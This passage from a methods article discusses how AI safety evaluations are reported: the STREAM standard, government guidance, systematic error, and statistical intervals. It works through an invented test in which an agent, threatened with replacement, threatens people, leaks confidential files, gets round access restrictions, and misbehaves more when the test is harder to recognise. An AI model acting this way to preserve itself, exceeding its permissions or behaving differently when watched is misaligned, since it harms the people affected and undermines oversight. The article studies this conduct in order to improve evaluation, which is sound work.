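| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling method and tools | Full detail, including temperature and limits on time or output |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs |
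| Other conditions | Results under major safety-relevant changes, or a statement that there are none | Summary statistics for each condition, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk, and the results that would have changed it | How much each test contributed, and whether the testers registered these conditions beforehand |

Version 1 of the standard covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, so behavioural safety tests are outside its scope. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields, such as cybersecurity. The standard assesses only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full points if the report lets readers see its flaws.

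Several criteria would work for behavioural tests with little change. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their criterion on thresholds with an imaginary laboratory test on which undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, while a higher score is only weak evidence of it. A behavioural test can have the same asymmetry, with frequent failures under mild pressure giving strong evidence of a problem but a low failure rate giving only weak evidence of safety.

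Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, so more effort is usually better in a capability test. But in a behavioural test, a tester who rewrites a scenario until the model misbehaves has shown only that the model can be led to misbehave. The failure rate in that scenario doesn't show how often the model misbehaves elsewhere. A behavioural report should therefore state how many versions of a scenario the tester tried and how they chose the final ones.

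STREAM's criterion on other conditions comes closest to requiring a condition difference, but a developer can earn the full point without running a second condition by explaining why there is none. STREAM also doesn't require an interval for the difference. In one of its model answers, an imaginary AI scores 47.3% (95% interval 42.1% to 52.5%) in the standard condition and 52.6% (47.9% to 57.3%) with better supporting software, and the notes give the gain as 5.3 points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval for that gain is about −1.7 to 12.3 points, so the software may not have helped.

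None of the 28 criteria concerns graded pressure. A report could meet all of them without giving a first-failure level, a 50% point or even the amount of stress the testers applied.

Under STREAM, developers may leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report. Behavioural testers could use the same arrangement to keep their scenarios out of future training data.

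### How three model reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

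At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part and 8 in full. Single tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, the best in the Claude 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

Some of the gaps would take almost no work to close. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind printed labelled confidence intervals but left out the scores of human experts. The other two printed the experts' scores but left out labelled confidence intervals. If Google DeepMind had included the experts' scores, readers could have seen that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of its six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

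Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. The most important of these for release decisions is stating which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the tests would combine into a verdict. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use and has since published such thresholds for GPT-6 Astra, so practice has improved on this point.

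Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, so they were grading others by their own standard. They sent draft assessments to the three companies for comment and accept that others might grade some criteria differently. Three reports from one spring are also too few to describe the industry today.

### Guidance from governments

NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

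The draft deals mainly with capabilities, although NIST notes that many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) proposes going further by having testers measure reliability separately from accuracy. The proposal is based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and deliberately caused technical faults.

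The agents often handled the faults well but failed when the same request was worded differently. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability barely improved. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from only a few benchmarks.

They ask for reports to include the variation between runs of each task, the change in performance under each kind of disturbance (a condition difference), and the worst outcomes along with the average. They do not propose increasing a disturbance in steps, so their method would not produce a 50% point. Five runs per task will also often miss rare failures, since a model that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs.

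*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It excludes tests of agents, tests of propensity and the interpretation of results, which make up nearly all of a behavioural safety report, though the network may cover them later. Some of its current advice still applies to these reports. Evaluators should use the same scoring rules and the same judge for everything they compare, check an automatic judge against people on a representative sample, and record each change to a prompt with the reason for it and its effect.

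The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a broader requirement. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires developers to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result comes from what the tester thinks it comes from, and external validity if the result carries over to real use. These are goals rather than a list of figures to publish. Still, a developer could hardly show that a pressure test has internal validity without a control condition, such as a run with neutral messages in place of the pressure messages, which PropensityBench did not include.

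NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a newer US government draft on uplift, the help a person gets from an AI model beyond what they already know. Government testers also already measure behaviour. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Models usually answered a question even when they had identified that the answer could also be used for harm. This is a finding about propensity, and neither STREAM nor the international guide covers how to report such findings.

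### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Confidence intervals describe random error, which shrinks as the tester adds runs or scenarios. *Systematic error* is the same in every run, so adding more does not reduce it. It can come from the *harness* (the software that gives the agent its tools and records what it does), from the wording of the instructions, or from scenarios so contrived that the model does not treat them as real.

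Suppose an agent would break a rule in 12% of real tasks, but an unusually stern sentence in the test instructions lowers the rate to 8%. If the tester observes exactly 8%, the Wilson intervals are as follows.

| Runs | 95% interval | Contains the real 12%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% to 15.0% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 6.5% to 9.8% | No |
| 10,000 | 7.5% to 8.5% | No |

The largest test is the most misleading, because its narrow interval makes readers confident in a number that is wrong for real tasks.

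The Virology Capabilities Test is a real example from capability testing. In OpenAI's report, o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. More runs of the easier version would only have confirmed the tie. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. The two versions also used slightly different sets of questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

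A tester can turn some systematic error into random error by varying its source. Imagine that five people each write the test's instructions in their own words, and the agent fails in 6%, 9%, 12%, 14% and 19% of a large number of runs. The average is 12% and the standard deviation between wordings is 4.9 points. With only five wordings, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is

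$$12 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{4.9}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12 \pm 6 \text{ points}.$$

Narrowing this interval would require more wordings, because more runs of each one would hardly help. The interval covers only the variation between wordings that people like these five would write. If every version is set in the same unrealistic office, the resulting error remains, and only a comparison with real use can reveal it.

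### Caveats as reruns

Many reports deal with systematic error in a sentence such as "results may depend on the wording of the prompt". This is true of every test, so readers can't learn from it how much the wording matters in a particular one. Changing the wording, rerunning the test and reporting the new result is more useful. METR did something similar when it recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under different assumptions and got values between about 5 and 12 hours.

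The constructed test, run with and without a threat of replacement, can illustrate this for behaviour. Suppose the tester repeats it four times, making one change each time but keeping the same 60 scenarios and 300 runs in each condition.

| Change | Baseline | With threat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main test) | 3% | 12% | 9 points |
| Baseline also gets a message, about an office move | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
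| A different person writes the threat | 3% | 7% | 4 points |
| The agent can hand the task to a human | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Invented-sounding names and other signs of a test removed | 4% | 21% | 17 points |

Random variation between runs could move the difference by about 3.5 points from one such test to the next. The office-move message changed it by only 1 point, so there is no sign that the arrival of a message alone causes the failures. The other changes had larger effects, and two of the results, 2 and 17 points, lie outside the main test's interval of 2.7 to 15.3 points. That interval allows for new scenarios but not for a new harness or more realistic details.

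A developer who sees the fourth row would probably give the agent a way to hand over its task. The last row is a reason to doubt the main result, because the model behaved worse when the test was harder to recognise. A small team that can afford only one or two reruns should test the assumptions it considers most likely to change the decision.

### The entry

The entry below is for the main test. Its two rates and their difference were calculated earlier, and the other details are invented to fit them.

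| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Model M, the released version. The filter that blocks some actions in the released product was off. |
| Scenarios | 60 simulated office tasks with email and files, run 5 times in each condition. The tester did not select them for provoking failures. |
| Definition of failure | The agent takes an action that its instructions forbid. A failed attempt counts. Asking for permission does not. |
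| Baseline | 9 failures in 300 runs (3%; 95% interval 0% to 7%), in 3 scenarios |
| With threat of replacement | 36 failures in 300 runs (12%; 5% to 19%), in 14 scenarios |
| Difference | 9 points (2.7 to 15.3). All three intervals are for new scenarios of this kind. |
| Stress level | One level tested, a single email announcing the replacement. The average failure rate did not reach 50% at that level. |
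| Decision threshold | Set before the test: extra safeguards if the upper end of the interval with the threat is above 10%. It is 19%, so they are required. |
| Failure modes (baseline, threat) | Gets round an access restriction: 9 runs, 8 runs. Threatens a person: 0, 14. Sends confidential files outside the company: 0, 14. The first forbidden action decides the mode. |
| Excluded runs | 9 runs stopped by server faults and repeated: 4 in the baseline, 5 with the threat. Depending on how they would have ended, the difference could be 7.5 to 10.5 points. |
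| Judge | A judge model flagged 52 runs. Two people read them all and confirmed 45. They also read 150 of the 548 other runs and found no failures. |
| Evaluation awareness | The model mentioned a test in 24 baseline runs and 45 runs with the threat. With signs of a test removed, the difference was 17 points. |
| Not shown | How often the model fails in ordinary work, how it reacts to stronger or repeated threats, and how it behaves with the filter on |

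Several rows each prevent a specific misreading. Without the row on safeguards, a reader might apply the 12% failure rate to the released product, where a filter would stop some of the failures. The row on stress shows that the test used a single email rather than a scale of increasing pressure. "The 50% point was not reached" would be a strong result after twelve levels of rising pressure, but here it means only that one email did not make the agent fail in half its runs.

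The threat did not increase the first failure mode, getting round access restrictions, so the agent does this for some other reason. Threats against people and leaks of files each occurred in 14 runs, but the threats came from only 3 scenarios and the leaks from 9. A developer could look for what those 3 scenarios have in common. The leaks are probably harder to predict in new situations because they are spread across more scenarios. The entry could include these scenario counts if there is space.

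Readers can apply the rule of three to the counts in the judge row and find that up to 2% of the 548 unflagged runs, or about 11, could be missed failures. The difference would fall to 5.3 points if all 11 were in the baseline and rise to 12.7 if all were in the runs with the threat. Reading the remaining 398 transcripts would remove this uncertainty, apart from mistakes by the people reading them, and may take less work than running new scenarios.

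The awareness row omits a comparison of failure rates between runs that mention a test and runs that don't, because the model's own output determined which group each run fell into. The rerun without signs of a test is better evidence of whether test awareness affects the failure rate.

### A true but misleading summary

A press release about the same test could include this accurate sentence: "Model M behaved safely in 92.5% of 600 runs and stayed below the 50% failure threshold even under threat."

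The 92.5% figure combines the two conditions, so it doesn't show that failures were four times as common with the threat. It would have been 96.2% with ten times as many baseline runs and the same failure rates.

The tester set a decision threshold of 10% for the upper end of the interval, and the model exceeded it. The "50% failure threshold" is not a decision threshold. The average also doesn't show that in six scenarios the model failed at least four times out of five under threat. The sentence doesn't mention that some of the failures were threats against people, or that the rate rose to 21% when the test was harder to recognise.

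The same data would also support an alarming headline: "Threat of shutdown makes AI four times as likely to break the rules." That headline leaves out the starting rate of 3% and the fact that four scenarios produced most of the increase. A fair summary still fits in one sentence: "A threat of replacement raised the share of runs with a forbidden action from 3% to 12% (difference 9 points, 95% interval 2.7 to 15.3), mostly because of four of the 60 scenarios, and the increase ranged from 2 to 17 points when we changed the set-up."
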